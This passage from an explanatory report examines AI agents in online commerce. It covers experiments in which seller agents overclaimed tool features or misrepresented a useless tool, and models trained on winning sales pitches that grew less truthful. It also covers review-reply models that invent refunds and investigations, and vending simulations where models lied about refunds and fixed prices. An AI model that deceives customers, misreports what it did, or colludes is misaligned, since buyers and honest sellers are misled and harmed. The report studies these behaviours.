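### Five current models selling data tools

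The seller agents in *Toolflation* ran on newer models and faced much milder pressure. They sold software tools rather than consumer products, specifically programs from the Apify store that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram pages. Using software let the researchers run every tool and record what it returned. For each site, they took ten popular tools and prepared 360 questions, each asking for one fact, such as a product's bestseller rank. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four of the ten could answer none. An AI shopper that picked Amazon tools at random would succeed 28% of the time.

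Each tool had its own seller agent, which received the current descriptions, the last round's selection counts, the vendor's original description and a real sample of the tool's output. Its one-sentence objective was to be selected more often in the next round. The prompt did not mention honesty or instruct the agent to beat anyone.

The AI shoppers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. For each question, a shopper saw the ten descriptions in a new random order, with no brand names, prices or ratings, and chose one tool. There were 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two shoppers and two sites, and in each market the sellers could rewrite their descriptions 19 times. A language model recorded which of twelve data fields, such as price or star rating, the sellers claimed in each description, and the researchers compared those claims with the tool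 outputs. They counted a claimed field as overclaimed if the tool returned it for fewer than half of the test products or accounts.

The table gives the Amazon results for the last five rounds. A range covers the two shoppers.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Unsupported claims per description | Overclaimed fields per description | Choices won by the best tool | Shoppers' success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
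| The vendors (before any rewriting) | 0.5 | 0.4 | about 63% | 87–89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 70% | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 1.1 | 49% | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 1.5–1.8 | 47% | 89–94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 1.2–1.3 | 21% | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 5.1–6.2 | 11% | 29–31% |

Under all five models, the descriptions came to claim more fields than the vendors had claimed, including some that the tools usually didn't return. The researchers named this growth toolflation, after monetary inflation. It stayed mild under four of the models, whose agents mostly added fields that appeared in their own sample output. Shoppers often did better than before with these agents, because a description that lists real capabilities makes it easier to pick the right tool. The fields these agents overclaimed were mostly honest errors, like the kettle's boiling time,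 because the sample contained the field even though the tool usually didn't return it.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, wrote descriptions in which about half of the claimed fields were missing from the sample output it had seen. The sellers also copied the most popular descriptions, and in one round the descriptions of six of the ten Amazon tools opened with the same sentence. Shoppers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly took the first one in the list, which was effectively a random choice because the order was shuffled. Their share of right choices fell from 89% to about 30% (108 of 360) on the Amazon questions and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

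One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the questions. For three rounds its Gemini agent described it more or less correctly, and no shopper chose it. In the fourth round the agent presented it as a product-data tool, copying the wording of real product-data tools, and later won up to 53 selections a round. Twice the agent went back to describing a seller database, and both times the selections stopped until it copied its rivals again. When the other four models ran the same tool for the same shopper, they ended with a description of a seller database and no selections.

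Honest sellers also lost business. Shoppers chose the best Amazon tool about 63% of the time with the vendors' own descriptions, but 11% of the time with Gemini's. Its share also fell with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's descriptions, to 21%, but shoppers lost almost nothing because they chose other capable tools instead.

The table is not a reliable ranking of models in general, because each model ran inside its own vendor's agent software, which may have affected its behaviour, and every market contained sellers of only one model. On a real marketplace, honest agents would compete with agents that exaggerate, and the experiment did not test how many of the honest ones would then stay honest. The shoppers also had no ratings to consult and never learned from a bad choice, whereas on a real marketplace a kettle without its advertised keep-warm function would soon get complaints.

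### Why false claims spread when talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it. *Toolflation* uses this idea to explain its results. Every seller wants buyers to choose its product, whatever the product can do. If a claim attracts buyers and costs nothing, sellers with bad products have as much reason to make it as sellers with good ones. Once they all make it, buyers can no longer use it to tell good products from bad ones.

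The kettle market from the discussion of lemons shows how much lying such a market can bear. Let q be the share of kettles that are good. All sellers of good kettles truthfully write "steel interior", and a share x of the sellers of bad kettles write it too. Given that a listing makes the claim, the probability that the kettle is good is:

P(good | claim) = q / [q + (1 − q) × x]

If half the kettles are good (q = 1/2) and nobody lies, the claim proves that a kettle is good. If one in five sellers of bad kettles lies, a kettle with the claim has an 83% chance of being good. If all of them lie, the chance is 50%, which is what a buyer would have guessed without reading the listing. In the earlier example, good kettles stayed on sale only if buyers thought the chance of getting one was at least two thirds. Here, the chance falls below two thirds when more than half of the sellers of bad kettles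 lie, and the sellers of good kettles then leave.

Cheap-talk theory explains why sellers gain from inflated claims and why shoppers end up ignoring them. It doesn't explain why agents built on four of the five models mostly avoided such claims, even though they had the same incentive to make them. The theory describes sellers who do whatever raises their sales, but a language model's behavior also depends on habits from its training. Those habits were the only protection buyers had in those markets.

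Sellers on a real marketplace usually risk returns, bad ratings and legal trouble when they make false claims. The theory fits best for credence attributes, which buyers cannot check even after the purchase.

### What agents learn from winning sales

The agents in these experiments ran on models whose training was already complete. A software vendor could also train a model on the texts that sold best, which may change how the model behaves. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon and was told to stay true to the product description. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which pitch would make them buy. The researchers trained each model on the winning pitches, and trained a second version on the customers' stated reasons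 as well. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products.

In one example from the results, the model wrote pitches for a protective Garmin watch case. Before training, its pitch did not mention the material. After training on winning pitches, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials". After training that included the customers' reasons, it described soft, flexible silicone, which the product description does not mention. The case may be silicone, but the model had no evidence for that.

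El and Zou's headline result is a 14% rise in deceptive marketing alongside about 6% more sales. The 14% is a relative increase, as the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 of 1,024 pitches before training to 27 after. A language model checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it found the same rate for the trained and untrained models. Qwen's rate rose more clearly, from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, but its sales hardly improved.

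The evidence is stronger in a variant where the simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of short biographies. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training, and the rate was higher in all three passes of the trained model than in any pass of the untrained one. Together, the results suggest that training for sales can make a model somewhat less truthful, though nearly all of the pitches remained acceptable.

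People also compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Only 38 people made these choices, across 49 products, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent answers. It shows only that the trained model wrote more persuasively. Most of the pitches people saw presumably contained no false claim, and nobody tested whether the false ones sold better.

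When Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model for customer service, however, rewarding outcomes that favoured the company did not significantly change the rate of false claims. Rewarding outcomes that favoured the customer reduced it from 51% to 40% with one of the training methods. The untrained model already made false claims in about half of its conversations, so the rate had less room to rise than in El and Zou's pitches. The training was also brief, and longer training could have a different effect.

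An agent can learn without retraining if it keeps notes on what worked. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents running on six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bid for service contracts. Each agent had a private profile of what it could deliver. Even when the prompt did not mention deception, an agent made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. Each agent then reviewed a session and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5 went from winning 6% of its bids to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%.

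The agents' written reflections suggest that their false claims were unlikely to be mistakes. When reflecting without guidance about honesty, Gemini explicitly chose a deceptive strategy 80% of the time and Qwen3-Max 60%. The agents could also identify all of their own false statements afterwards. The 84–94% deception rates count a session as deceptive if it contains a single falsehood, so a rate per claim would be lower. Even so, an AI merchant that revises its approach after every slow week would be learning in much the same way as these agents.

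### When honesty instructions work

A seller who wants accurate listings would naturally tell the agent to be honest. This largely failed in Yang and colleagues' market but worked well in *Toolflation*. *Toolflation* reran the Amazon market with Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers and added one sentence telling each agent to describe only what its tool returned. Unsupported claims fell from 3.9 to 0.8 per description, and shoppers' success rose from 41% to 94%. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the different results.

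The wording is probably not the main factor, because the sentence that worked closely resembles the strict rule and the original instruction that failed in the brand-catalogue market.

Differences between the models are a more plausible explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash is newer than anything Yang and colleagues tested, and it may follow instructions better. Models also responded differently to the same words in their tests, where the warning about consequences worked on two of the four. But a model's age can't fully explain how often it makes false claims. Llama 3.1 8B is older and smaller than most of the models discussed here, yet it misrepresented only 2.28% of products when El and Zou asked it for a pitch that stayed true to the description. Given a strong incentive in Liu and colleagues' customer-service test, the same model made false claims in about half of its conversations. The tasks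 and scoring differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests the prompt and the situation matter a great deal.

That points to the pressure in the prompt as a cause. The *Toolflation* agents only had to be selected more often. Yang and colleagues' agents were told either that beating competitors was their only objective or that they should ignore generic disclaimers, and an agent could reasonably treat the honesty instruction as one of those disclaimers. When a prompt contains conflicting instructions, a fabricated attribute partly reflects which one the model followed. The line about disclaimers can't explain all the fabrication, though, because the rate was at least as high with the text that lacked it.

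*Toolflation* also tested a higher-pressure prompt, which said the agent's revenue depended entirely on being selected. Unsupported claims under Gemini 3.8 Flash then rose to 5.4 per description. But the researchers never combined the sentence about revenue with the one about honesty. Testing them together would be the most useful next step, because a seller's prompt could easily contain both.

The researchers' counting method may also exaggerate the conflict. Suppose an honesty instruction cuts an agent's additions from ten false and two true attributes to two false and one true. Buyers then see a fifth as many false claims, but the fabrication rate only falls from 83% to 67%. Yang and colleagues report rates, not counts, so their instructions may have helped buyers more than the percentages suggest. But the 0.8 unsupported claims that remained in *Toolflation* were still more than the 0.5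 in the vendors' original descriptions.

The agents also had different material. The *Toolflation* sellers had a real sample of their tool's output and wrote free text. Yang and colleagues' merchants had a list of permitted attribute fields, many of them empty, and competed with rivals who had filled theirs in. Marketplaces use similar forms for their search filters, so Yang and colleagues' experiment, which had the less encouraging results, is more realistic in this respect.

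The pressure and the model seem to matter more than the exact wording. An importer who uses a current model, gives it a complete product record and asks for accuracy without also demanding that it win can probably expect few false claims. Even then, Ying and colleagues' results are a reason for some caution. When they steered their agents' reflections towards honesty, Qwen3-Max decided to stop deceiving in 90% of cases, but Kimi K2 did so in only 60% and chose to deceive in 30%.

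Buyers can't count on any of this, because the seller or the seller's software vendor writes the prompt. An importer who profits from the keep-warm claim has little reason to add the sentence about honesty, and shoppers can't tell whether it is there.

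## How AI-written replies to reviews and complaints can mislead

A buyer who finds that a kettle lacks the advertised keep-warm function can say so in a review, so later shoppers know not to rely on the listing. But the agent that wrote the listing may also answer the review. Its reply can mislead people about things that are even harder for them to check than the product, such as whether anyone investigated the complaint or refunded the buyer.

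### From complaint to posted reply

Software that answers reviews first classifies the complaint, for instance as a late delivery, a wrong item, a defect or a safety problem. A kettle that leaks boiling water is a safety problem, and a careful seller would have the software pass the complaint to a person straight away.

Next the software looks for the reviewer's order. This can fail because reviewers often use nicknames, and the service may not show the seller which order a review belongs to. Without a match, the agent has only the review to work from, so any detail it adds about the order is a guess.

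A language model then drafts the reply from the review, any order details the software found, and the seller's instructions on tone and length. Next, the software checks the draft. Simple filters catch insults and phone numbers, but to catch a false statement, the software has to compare each factual sentence with a record. Sometimes no record exists, because few sellers log every conversation with the factory.

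Finally, the software posts the reply or queues it for approval. A seller may review every reply, review only replies to ratings of three stars or fewer, or let the software post everything without approval. Approval helps less if the reviewer sees only the customer's review and the draft, because they can judge the tone but can't tell whether a refund went out. A safer design has the payment system issue the refund first and lets the agent write "we have refunded you" only after the payment is confirmed.

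Services differ in what a seller can answer in public and in how easily software can do it. This was roughly the position in 2025:

| Service | Public answers | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Google Business Profile | To any review of the business | Outside software can post replies |
| Amazon | To feedback about the seller, but not to product reviews (since December 2020) | Brand owners can send unhappy reviewers a private message from Amazon's templates |
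| eBay | One reply to each feedback comment | Outside software can post replies; eBay's own assistant drafts private messages |
| Etsy | To critical reviews, after which the buyer can't edit the review | Sellers usually paste in a draft |
| Trustpilot | To any review of the company | Trustpilot offers AI drafts; outside software can post replies |
| Yelp | To any review, publicly or by private message | Approved partners' software can post replies |

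A false reply to an Amazon product review mostly harms the buyer who complained, since nobody else sees it. On the other services, a false reply can also mislead everyone who reads the complaint later.

### Why sellers want to answer every complaint

*Online reputation management* (Proserpio and Zervas, 2017), a study of replies written by people, found that hotels that began to reply to reviews gained 0.12 stars and received 12% more reviews. It compared the same hotels on different travel sites, mainly TripAdvisor, where many managers replied, and Expedia, where few did. A renovation or a bad month should change a hotel's ratings on both sites, but replies on TripAdvisor should mostly affect TripAdvisor. The comparison matters because hotels tended to start replying just after their ratings had fallen, and ratings often recover without any help.

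A gain of 0.12 stars can affect how review sites rank a hotel because, as INFORMS's *Want to improve your business's online ratings?* (2017) points out, ratings vary little over time. Such small gains may influence AI shoppers even more. In the mock shop described earlier, an extra tenth of a star helped a product more than a 10% price cut did.

The researchers do not think guests had become more satisfied. They argue that unhappy guests became less willing to post a short, unsupported complaint once they knew that a manager would read it. "It is almost like someone is looking behind your shoulder," Zervas told INFORMS. It doesn't take many missing complaints to produce such an effect. If a hotel has 100 reviews averaging 4.0 stars and four of the one-star reviews had never been written, the average would be 4.125. (This can't be the whole explanation, because the total number of reviews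 rose. Replies must also have brought in more reviews that weren't negative.)

Whether later guests are better off depends on which complaints disappeared. The researchers call the missing complaints indefensible, but a short complaint can be true, and "the lid leaks" is enough for most kettle buyers. The negative reviews that guests did write became longer, which helps readers who want details.

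Judith Chevalier, Yaniv Dover and Dina Mayzlin reached a partly different conclusion in *Channels of Impact* (2018). They looked at hotels' reviews immediately before and after managers began to reply, and compared the change with the same hotels' reviews on sites that didn't allow replies. Replies led to more reviews, especially negative ones. They attribute this to guests complaining more when they think the management is listening and might fix something. The two studies differ on the number of complaints, but in both, guests react to a sign that someone reads their reviews.

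An automated reply doesn't show that anyone has read the review. Suppose half of all sellers act on complaints and answer 60% of their reviews, while the other half don't act on complaints and answer 15%. A shopper who sees a reply can then infer an 80% chance that the seller acts on complaints. If software answers every review for both groups, that chance falls to 50%, the same as if the shopper had seen no replies at all. In 2017 roughly one in three TripAdvisor reviews got a reply, so there was plenty of room for software to raise the reply rate.

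### How readers judge a reply written by AI

Readers seem to like AI-written text, but they also seem to prefer thinking that a person wrote it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated texts by humans and by AI for several kinds of empathy. They rated the AI texts higher for motivational empathy, roughly the wish to help, regardless of who they thought had written them. For emotional empathy, they gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the text, and the real author made no difference.

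*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study with 261 participants, found that telling readers AI had written a text generally lowered their view of the writer's trustworthiness, care, competence and likability, especially in social and emotional situations. The size of the drop also depended on how much human effort remained visible and how much the reader knew about AI.

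Neither study used replies to product reviews, so the size of the effect for a seller is unknown. But it is fairly clear that a seller who wants to look caring has a reason to use the AI text, leave out the label and sign it with a person's name.

A "Written with AI" label would correct only part of the problem. It shows who chose the words, but a buyer whose kettle leaks mainly wants to know whether the promised refund is real.

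### Invented facts in generated replies

The most detailed evidence on false facts in review replies comes from hotels. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) trained Llama 2, an open language model, on 1,200 TripAdvisor reviews, 1,000 of them negative, and the managers' replies.

Training of this kind can teach a model to make things up. Managers know things that the review doesn't mention. One motel owner, for example, explained that all the cheaper rooms had been taken that night. A model that sees only the review during training can't infer this, yet the training rewards it for producing the owner's reply. It learns that a good reply contains specific facts about rooms and bookings, and later it invents them.

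To address this, Wang and Ge gave the model those facts during training. They had GPT-4 extract the facts from each manager's reply and placed them next to the review, so that the model could learn to take facts from its input. A person checked 100 of these extractions and found that 99.7% of the facts were correct. When the trained model wrote replies, it again received only the review.

Three annotators then read replies to 40 negative reviews and listed every objective fact that was neither in the review nor a reasonable inference from it. The version trained without the extra facts averaged 5.825 invented facts per reply, and the improved version averaged 0.067.

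The 5.825 rate comes from a model trained in a way that encourages invention, so it is not typical of chatbots. An ordinary Llama 2 chat model that could look up facts collected from each hotel's earlier replies averaged 0.283. The higher figure is more relevant to a software vendor that trains a model on its clients' old replies and gives it no other information.

The worst example is a reply to a guest who had paid for an upgraded room and got the cheapest one. The model that wasn't given the extra facts addressed the guest by an invented name, described a booking error and a free upgrade, reported a $5 million renovation and signed off as the general manager. The annotators listed nine inventions, but they did not include the reply's statement that the hotel had "addressed this issue with our reservations and front office teams".

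This omission affects how to interpret the improved model's low count. Its reply to the same guest supposedly contains no invented facts, yet it assures the guest that the lack of response "is not typical", though the model had no information about what was typical at that hotel. In another sample, the improved model claimed to have "spoken at length with the management team" and with the employees concerned, which cannot have happened. The method nearly eliminated false names, prices and renovations, but evidently not false accounts of how the hotel had handled the complaint, which are what an unhappy customer cares about.

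The training may encourage the model to make up explanations. It uses managers' replies as the preferred examples, and for complaints about slow or inflexible procedures it teaches the model to favour explanations and remedies over sympathy. This is sensible for a manager, who can find out what went wrong, but a model with no access to the hotel can do it only by inventing an explanation.

Three evaluators compared replies to 200 negative reviews. They preferred the improved model's reply to GPT-4's in 71.8% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 7.2%. They also preferred the improved model's replies to the real managers' replies more often than not. But they judged how well each reply addressed the complaint and had no hotel records, so they could have preferred a convincing invention as easily as a true explanation.

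Wang and Ge suggest either sorting the reviews so that some go to a person, or having a person revise and finalize every draft the model writes.

### A one-star review of the kettle

Suppose a buyer gives the kettle one star and writes, "Lid leaked boiling water on the second day. I emailed twice and nobody answered." The importer's records show that the kettle arrived on 6 March, both emails went unanswered and the buyer has received no refund. They also show 14 earlier complaints about the lid among 900 kettles sold. Buyers can return a kettle for free within 30 days.

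An agent drafts the reply below. The middle column gives the record needed for each sentence to be safe to post.

| Sentence in the draft | Record needed | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| "We're sorry to hear about the lid." | None | – |
| "Our team answered your email within a day." | Message log | No answer sent (false denial) |
| "This is the first complaint we've had about it." | Complaint log | 14 earlier complaints (false denial) |
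| "We have inspected the batch and found no fault." | Inspection report | No inspection (invented investigation) |
| "Leaks happen when people overfill the kettle." | Test result, and a sign that this buyer overfilled it | Neither (blaming the customer) |
| "We have refunded your $40." | Payment record | No payment (invented remedy) |
| "You can return it free of charge until 5 April." | Delivery date and returns policy | Correct |

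Only the first and last sentences can stay as they are. The importer could make the refund sentence true by paying the $40, and could replace the second sentence with an apology for not answering. The line about overfilling is the hardest to judge. It might be true in general, since overfilled kettles do sometimes leak, but here it implies to other shoppers that the buyer did something wrong.

Models write sentences like these without being told to deceive. One guest in Wang and Ge's data complained of heavy smoke from a hotel fireplace and left early. A version of their model generated a public reply that began by saying the hotel believed "we have resolved this situation directly with the guest". Another guest had booked a room on the promise of "unsurpassed views" and had no view. The generated reply blamed the booking agent and stated that the hotel's room descriptions make clear which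 rooms lack a lake view, although the model had been given neither the descriptions nor the booking.

People write defensive replies too. Wang and Ge had to remove from their training data managers' replies that dismissed complaints or attacked the guest personally, and found that a model trained too closely on the remaining replies could still produce confrontational ones.

### Personal data, pressure and mass apologies

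A reply can also do harm when every statement in it is true. An agent with access to the order record may publish too much of it: "Anna, the courier left your kettle at 14 Mill Road at 3.15 pm." The seller may want to show that the delivery arrived, but the reply gives the customer's name and address to anyone who reads the page. The agent needs the order record to check its reply for invented details, but most of the record should never appear in the reply.

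Sellers usually use private messages to press buyers to change a rating, for example "We'll send your $40 as soon as you've changed your review to five stars." Even if the refund is real, later shoppers see a rating that the seller bought. A person soon tires of writing such messages, but an agent can send them to every unhappy buyer each week at almost no cost. The law and most marketplaces restrict threats and payments of this kind.

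Sham apologies posted under many complaints can mislead buyers without saying anything false about a particular order. The importer's agent could write "We take this very seriously and have passed it on to our product team" under all 15 complaints about the lid, varying the wording slightly each time. If nobody on the product team receives the complaints, all 15 replies are false, but buyers can't tell this from one reply. The varied wording also makes the pattern harder to spot than if the agent had posted identical replies.

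Other shoppers could judge whether the importer's apologies were sincere only by what happened later. If customers are still complaining about the lid after six months of apologies, the product team has probably not done much about it.

### What agents write to rival businesses

The hotel replies were single texts by a model that was not running a business. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, a simulation built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Typically four agents share a location and its customers. They set prices, order stock and email one another, and each is scored on its own profit. Their instructions are to run the business profitably, with nothing for or against deception.

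Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails written by 13 models in 20 simulated years. The results show what commercial agents assert in writing when nobody has asked them to lie. They don't show how often an agent would mislead a customer, because the recipients were rival businesses run by AI.

The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion, such as a proposal to fix prices. A language model sorted the emails, and a separate program checked their factual claims against the simulator's records. About 325 emails (12.6%) were misaligned. Roughly 65% of those, or about 8% of all emails, contained false factual claims.

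The overall rate was fairly similar when the researchers repeated the whole procedure with two other models as judges, which gave 11.5% and 10.4%. It may be too low, because the main judge flagged only four of the seven misaligned emails in a set of 50 that one of the researchers had labelled by hand.

Most of the false claims were about things the agents said they had done. Payments accounted for 137 and deliveries of goods to another agent for 70, together 84.5% of the total. Replies to complaints can include the same kind of claim, such as "I've sent you the money."

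Li and colleagues searched summaries of the agents' reasoning for explicit signs of intent to deceive. In 131 cases involving false factual claims, the main judge found no such signs, while the other two judges found them in four and five cases. Summaries can leave out a lot, so this doesn't rule out lying, but carelessness would explain much of the pattern. Of 755 emails containing at least one claim the agent could have looked up, only 15.5% were sent directly after the agent had checked every such claim.

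More checking by the agents might not have prevented false claims. They had a bank ledger that would have shown that all 137 of their false claims about payments were wrong, and in 73% of those cases the agent had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. For a seller who automates replies, giving the agent access to the order record therefore doesn't guarantee that its replies will match the record. Software outside the model should compare the finished text with the record, as the simulator's checking program did.

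Agents also often broke their promises. When an otherwise unobjectionable email promised to transfer money or goods, the agent did so 31.5% of the time. Oddly, agents kept more of their promises in misaligned emails (56.9%). An agent could therefore sincerely promise to send a replacement lid and then never send it.

The odds of an email being misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. The link is weaker under the other two judges (1.36 and 1.31), and neither of those results is statistically distinguishable from no effect. If the link is real, it could matter for replies, because a seller that runs out of stock has more disappointed buyers to answer and no replacements to offer. There is stronger evidence that agents respond in kind. A recent misaligned email from a rival raised the odds of a misaligned email back to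 that rival by a factor of 1.65.

### What agents running shops did about refunds

In an earlier version of the simulation, where simulated customers could complain, some agents handled refunds dishonestly. The best-known case involves Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A customer asked for a refund on an out-of-date Snickers bar. According to an account carried by Radio Royal, the model agreed but then reconsidered, reasoning that it could skip the refund "since every dollar matters". Inc. reported that the refund was for $3.50. The model ended its year with about $8,017.

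The model had instructions to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance. As with the merchants who were told to ignore generic disclaimers, it is hard to tell how much of the behavior came from the model's own tendency and how much from following an extreme instruction. But the instruction did not require the model to promise the refund first. The customer would have been better off with a plain refusal, because she could then have complained to somebody else.

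Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview habitually lied about refunds, and that Opus 4.8 no longer did but still fixed prices. Deceptive negotiation returned with the next release. In one case from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Claude Opus 5 made a record average of $11,182 a year while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An importer who tested one version of a model would therefore have to test the next one too.

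Real shops run by agents have mostly had the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude that the staff called Claudius. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost. Claudius also made false statements to its customers. For a time it told them to send payments to a nonexistent account, and while claiming to be a human in a blue blazer, it offered to deliver orders in person. Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

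According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025. Agents made all the business decisions, and customers could send them requests in a workplace chat. Unlike typical online shoppers, these customers know they are dealing with an AI, many of them enjoy testing it, and they can easily reach the people responsible for it.

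The difference between the real and simulated shops probably comes more from their instructions and customers than from one kind being real. An office shop can give away tungsten cubes at little cost, but a merchant with thin margins would soon tell the agent to be stricter about refunds. In the customer-service experiment by Liu and colleagues, pressure to avoid refunds led several models to lie to customers about what they were owed.

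## How sellers use AI to distort ratings, reviews and seller identities

A misleading reply to a one-star review about a kettle's leaking lid doesn't remove the review, which still counts towards the kettle's average rating. Some sellers tamper with the rating itself by posting fake reviews, attacking rivals, placing fake orders, taking over another product's reviews or starting again under a new name. Language models have made the writing almost free, but most of these methods also need accounts, deliveries or identity documents, which a language model can't supply by itself.

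### How far a few reviews move a rating

If a product has n ratings with an average of R, and someone adds k ratings of r stars each, the new average is:

new average = (n × R + k × r) / (n + k)

Say the importer's kettle has 50 ratings averaging 4.2 stars, and an established rival has 1,000 ratings with the same average.

| Ratings added | Importer's new average (50 ratings before) | Rival's new average (1,000 ratings before) |
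|---|---|---|
| 5 five-star | 4.27 | 4.20 |
| 10 five-star | 4.33 | 4.21 |
| 5 one-star | 3.91 | 4.18 |
| 10 one-star | 3.67 | 4.17 |

A one-star rating moves the average four times as far as a five-star rating, because it lies 3.2 stars below the average and five stars is only 0.8 above it. The importer would need eight extra five-star ratings to gain a tenth of a star, but two one-star ratings are enough to lose it. The rival would need 143 five-star ratings for the same gain. (Some marketplaces give more weight to recent or verified ratings, so their numbers would differ a little.)

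Ratings from eight invented customers would therefore be enough to raise a small seller's average by the tenth of a star that swayed AI shoppers in the mock shop described earlier.

### AI writes the praise, and people post it

Before language models, fake praise depended on recruiting people. Which? (2022), a British consumer organisation, talked to agents who recruited Amazon reviewers through Facebook. The reviewer chose a product, bought it and got a refund only after posting a five-star review. Amazon would see a real account, a full-price order and a delivery, as it would with any satisfied customer, while the refund went through PayPal. Recruitment is the weak point because the agents have to advertise to strangers, and several of them opened the conversation with an identical message.

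*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes black markets for reviews that operate openly, often on Facebook, where sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialized websites run similar operations and coordinate "individuals or bots". Osborne also points out that honest sellers who lose business to bought reviews, and cannot fight back, are tempted to buy some themselves.

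According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), Singapore's consumer regulator found that one operator had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including hair studios, restaurants and funeral services. Packages cost between 139 and 219 Singapore dollars. The operator used generative AI to write reviews in varied styles with local details and small imperfections, and some described initial doubts before ending positively. His software could take details from a client's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews and work them into new ones, and clients could edit the drafts.

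He then recruited people on Telegram and paid them to post the reviews. If a platform removed any, he replaced them, up to 30% of the number the client had bought, so he evidently expected some removals. He has since admitted to generating the reviews and paying the reviewers.

An earlier Singapore case involved fake reviews under the names of real customers who had not agreed to them. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) explains that a car-care business had posted fake five-star reviews on its page for two years. A real customer's name makes a review look authentic, but the customer may find it, as one woman did. She complained, and the regulator then confirmed with seven other customers that the same had happened to them.

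No good estimate exists of how much of the trade still relies on paid people. Osborne's mention of bots suggests that some operators don't use them, but the Singapore operator still paid people to post even after automating the writing and tracking. This may be because platforms judge accounts as well as text. A paid reviewer has a phone, a payment card and perhaps years of ordinary purchases, which would be expensive to fake for every review.

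### AI-written reviews and fake reviews

A fake review is one that doesn't reflect a real customer's experience. Whether AI wrote it is a separate matter, and all four combinations occur:

| | Reflects a real customer's experience | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | A buyer describes the leaking lid in her own words | A paid reviewer praises a kettle he has never switched on |
| AI wrote it | A buyer asks a chatbot to tidy up her complaint | A seller's software invents a buyer |

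Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, discuss honest uses of AI in reviews. Customers ask chatbots to improve their wording, and a platform may offer an AI draft to customers reluctant to write. These reviews can still make recommendations worse. When Ziv and colleagues trained recommendation software on hotel reviews, it performed better with human-written reviews than with AI-written ones, even though they had matched the AI versions to the guests' actual ratings.

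The largest published counts of fake reviews don't separate those written by AI from those written by people. Amazon says it blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024. Trustpilot, a website where people review companies, removed 7.8 million in 2025 (11% of all the reviews it received), up from 4.5 million in 2024 (NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026)). Trustpilot warned that bad actors are using AI to scale up. This may well explain part of the increase, but better detection would also raise removals, and nobody can count the fakes that stayed up.

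There is no comparably solid estimate of how many reviews are written by AI. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) reviewed earlier research in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* and found the evidence inconsistent, partly because researchers use different data and labels and often test on synthetic reviews.

Companies that sell AI detectors can estimate the share of reviews written by AI, but detection errors can distort the estimate. A hypothetical detector might catch 80% of AI-written reviews and wrongly flag 3% of human ones. If AI wrote 5% of reviews, this detector would flag 6.85% of all reviews, and about two in five of those flags would be wrong. If AI wrote none, it would still flag 3%. A vendor's estimate of a few percent is therefore hard to interpret without an error rate measured on recent reviews whose authors are known. Vendors also have a commercial interest in reporting high estimates.

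Among the studies that Lerman and colleagues cite, Meng and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither people nor language models could distinguish AI-generated fake product reviews from real ones. Other researchers found differences, such as that AI reviews were easier to read but less specific and less emotional. These differences may disappear as models improve, and an operator can already remove some of them by giving the model details from genuine reviews.

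Readers trust reviews that contain specific details. Simon Fraser University's *Fake doctor reviews trusted more than real ones, SFU study finds* (2026) reports that people often found fake reviews of clinicians more credible and helpful than genuine ones, because the fakes contained personal health details that real patients hesitate to publish. The study isn't about AI or shopping, and people reviewing a kettle have less reason to withhold details. But it suggests that advice to trust detailed reviews could backfire.

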